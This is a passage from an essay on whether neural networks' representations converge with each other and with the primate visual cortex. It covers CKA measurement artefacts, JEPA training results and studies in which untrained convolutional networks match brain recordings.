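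*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews three reasons Huh and colleagues gave to expect networks' representations to converge. Each task a network must solve rules out some representations, so fewer are possible when it must solve many. A bigger network is more likely to find the best of those that remain. Bigger networks may also be more biased toward simple solutions, which narrows the options further. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* separates the claim that networks share structure from the claims that the shared part is growing and that it represents the world accurately, and evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

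Convergence is hard to measure because making a network wider or deeper can raise similarity scores by itself, as *The Platonic Brain* (2026) explains, citing Gröger and colleagues. This can happen with CKA, the similarity measure that Dapello and colleagues used for matching IT. Suppose two networks give each image a random list of numbers. If the lists are much longer than the number of images, the product of two different images' lists is tiny compared with the product of any list with itself. Both networks then produce almost the same table of products, with large values on the diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere. CKA approaches 1, although the networks have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues therefore correct each score for the similarity that would arise by chance. According to Mahner and colleagues, the agreement that remains is mainly about which images are close neighbours.

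*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compared 204 pairs of vision and language models. Larger models generally had more similar representations, but this trend weakened when the test also required the distances between items to match. The representations of large models therefore seem to match better on which items are related than on how closely they are related.

Scale may not be the main cause of the agreement either. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) studies joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn to predict the representation of one view from that of another. It proves that if each training pair consists of two observations of the same scene, networks trained separately on images and on text learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, which leaves all distances unchanged. It also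 bounds how far apart the representations can be when the pairs don't fully meet this condition. Language models train on worse pairs, because they predict the next word from earlier parts of the same document.

LeCun tested this with up to 940 million texts that accompany web images. Training on well-matched descriptions of the same scene took 42 times fewer samples than predicting the next word to reach the same agreement with vision networks. A text network trained this way, with 109 million weights, agreed with the image networks DINOv2 (2023) and CLIP (2021) better than any language model in the comparison, the largest of which had 72 billion weights, about 660 times as many. The better training objective therefore helped more than the extra size. But the objective is a general method that adds no theory of objects or space, so Sutton could reasonably count the result as support for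 learning. It also depends on someone having matched the descriptions.

Among Mahner and colleagues' 162 vision networks, the larger and more accurate ones did not share noticeably more dimensions with the rest, which suggests that growth does not cause convergence. The number of shared dimensions had a correlation of 0.08 with the number of weights and −0.04 with ImageNet accuracy. Six networks trained on a much larger version of ImageNet shared no more dimensions than six trained on the usual one, although a comparison that small could miss a modest effect.

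Convergence was also incomplete. The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54, while repeated runs on one network typically agreed at about 0.84. Dimensions found in only one network contributed as much to its similarity structure as the shared ones. Tuning nine networks on human similarity judgments increased the sharing in eight of them and improved their predictions of both IT and human choices. In this study, tuning on human data moved networks towards the common representation more reliably than increasing their size did. Most of the networks were built for tasks that people find useful, so some of what they share may reflect human choices about what to train.

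### The gaps between networks and brains

Huh and colleagues speculated that the brain's visual representations are another case of convergence. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault takes this as the default expectation and looks for exceptions. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) argues that if the hypothesis held exactly for brains, neuroscientists could wait for AI models to improve. The paper lists four gaps that suggest it does not hold exactly, including a predictive gap and a geometry gap.

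Networks explain only about half of the variance in IT neurons, and scores have stayed at similar levels for ten years. Mineault cites the decline reported by Linsley and colleagues and the plateau reported by Gokce and Schrimpf, and sees no sign that larger and more diverse datasets will close this predictive gap. That is a fair reading of the monkey data, but Meta's results with human recordings are a reason for some doubt.

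Muzellec and Kar tested how well neurons predict a network's features, the reverse of the usual test, using 288 recording sites in two monkeys (Exame, *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro*, 2026). The neurons predicted the network's features less well than the network predicted the neurons. This imbalance, called the geometry gap, suggests that networks have many features that the brain lacks. Increasing a network's capacity improved its predictions of neurons but made the reverse predictions worse, so a larger network can score better on the usual test by adding some useful features along with many that have no counterpart in the brain. Adversarially trained networks did better on the reverse test, and Mineault suggests that many of the extra features are brittle and don't help a network generalise.

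This seems to conflict with the finding of Chen and Bonner (2025) that brains and networks share a small set of universal dimensions. Mineault explains that the method used to find them gives most weight to dimensions with a large variance. Suppose a network and a brain share ten dimensions with a variance of 8 each, and each also has 1,000 of its own with a variance of 0.02. CKA adds up squared variances, so the shared dimensions contribute 640 and the others 0.4. The score would be 0.999, although 99% of the dimensions in each system are missing from the other. A network can therefore share a few high-variance dimensions with the brain and differ from it in almost all the others. Whether those other dimensions matter depends on the task, and adversarial attacks exploit small differences.

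### Matching cortex without training

Some of the best evidence for built-in structure comes from untrained networks. In November 2025, Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner published a study of dozens of these, including convolutional networks, transformers and fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all the units in the previous layer. They compared the networks' responses to images of objects, people and animals with the brain activity of people and monkeys who had seen the same images.

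SciTechDaily reported that giving transformers and fully connected networks many more units changed little, but the same kind of change made convolutional networks much more like the brain. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* describes the best ones as strikingly close to classic trained networks. Width alone could help by giving the regression more units to choose from, but this also applies to transformers, so the benefit must also depend on convolution.

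Bonner argued that if massive training were the crucial factor, changes to the architecture alone could not produce brain-like networks. Wang and Ponce (2025), in *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, a commentary on the study, more cautiously claim that structure alone can help to explain the match. This caution is justified because trained networks explain only about half of the variance in IT. An untrained network that equals them also explains only about half, and may predict a different part of the response.

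*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* reports a stronger result. The study used an evolutionary algorithm to search for convolutional architectures that resembled the brain, and the best ones, with random weights, matched it better than trained classifiers did. These networks still depended on data, because the search selected them for their match to brain recordings. That information entered through the architecture instead of the weights, much as it does in biological evolution.

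In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, the untrained network matched V1 better than a trained one but classified images no better than chance. Its advantage in V1 disappeared when the images had the same low resolution as those used in training. The same comparison found no reliable difference in how well networks matched IT, although their accuracy ranged from 10% to 75%.

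Built-in structure also seems to help most in early visual areas. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) found that hand-designed filters, tuned to the angle and width of stripes, predicted V1 much better than learned networks. Ordinary training on labels improved only modestly on random weights, while adversarial training improved the match to V1 and V2 significantly more. This fits Gokce and Schrimpf's finding that scale improves the match to V1 least, to IT more, and to behaviour most. A designer might therefore build in the early stages and leave the later ones to learning, as VOneNet does.

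Bonner expects that a brain-like starting point could dramatically speed up learning, which is the claim with the most practical value. To test it, researchers could train the wide convolutional networks and ordinary networks of the same size on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 images, and compare their accuracy on new images each time. If the wide networks did better, the number of extra images the ordinary ones needed to catch up would show how much data the structure replaces, which is k in the orchard example. Researchers could also test both on silhouettes and attacked images, where extra photographs of the usual kind may never close the gap.
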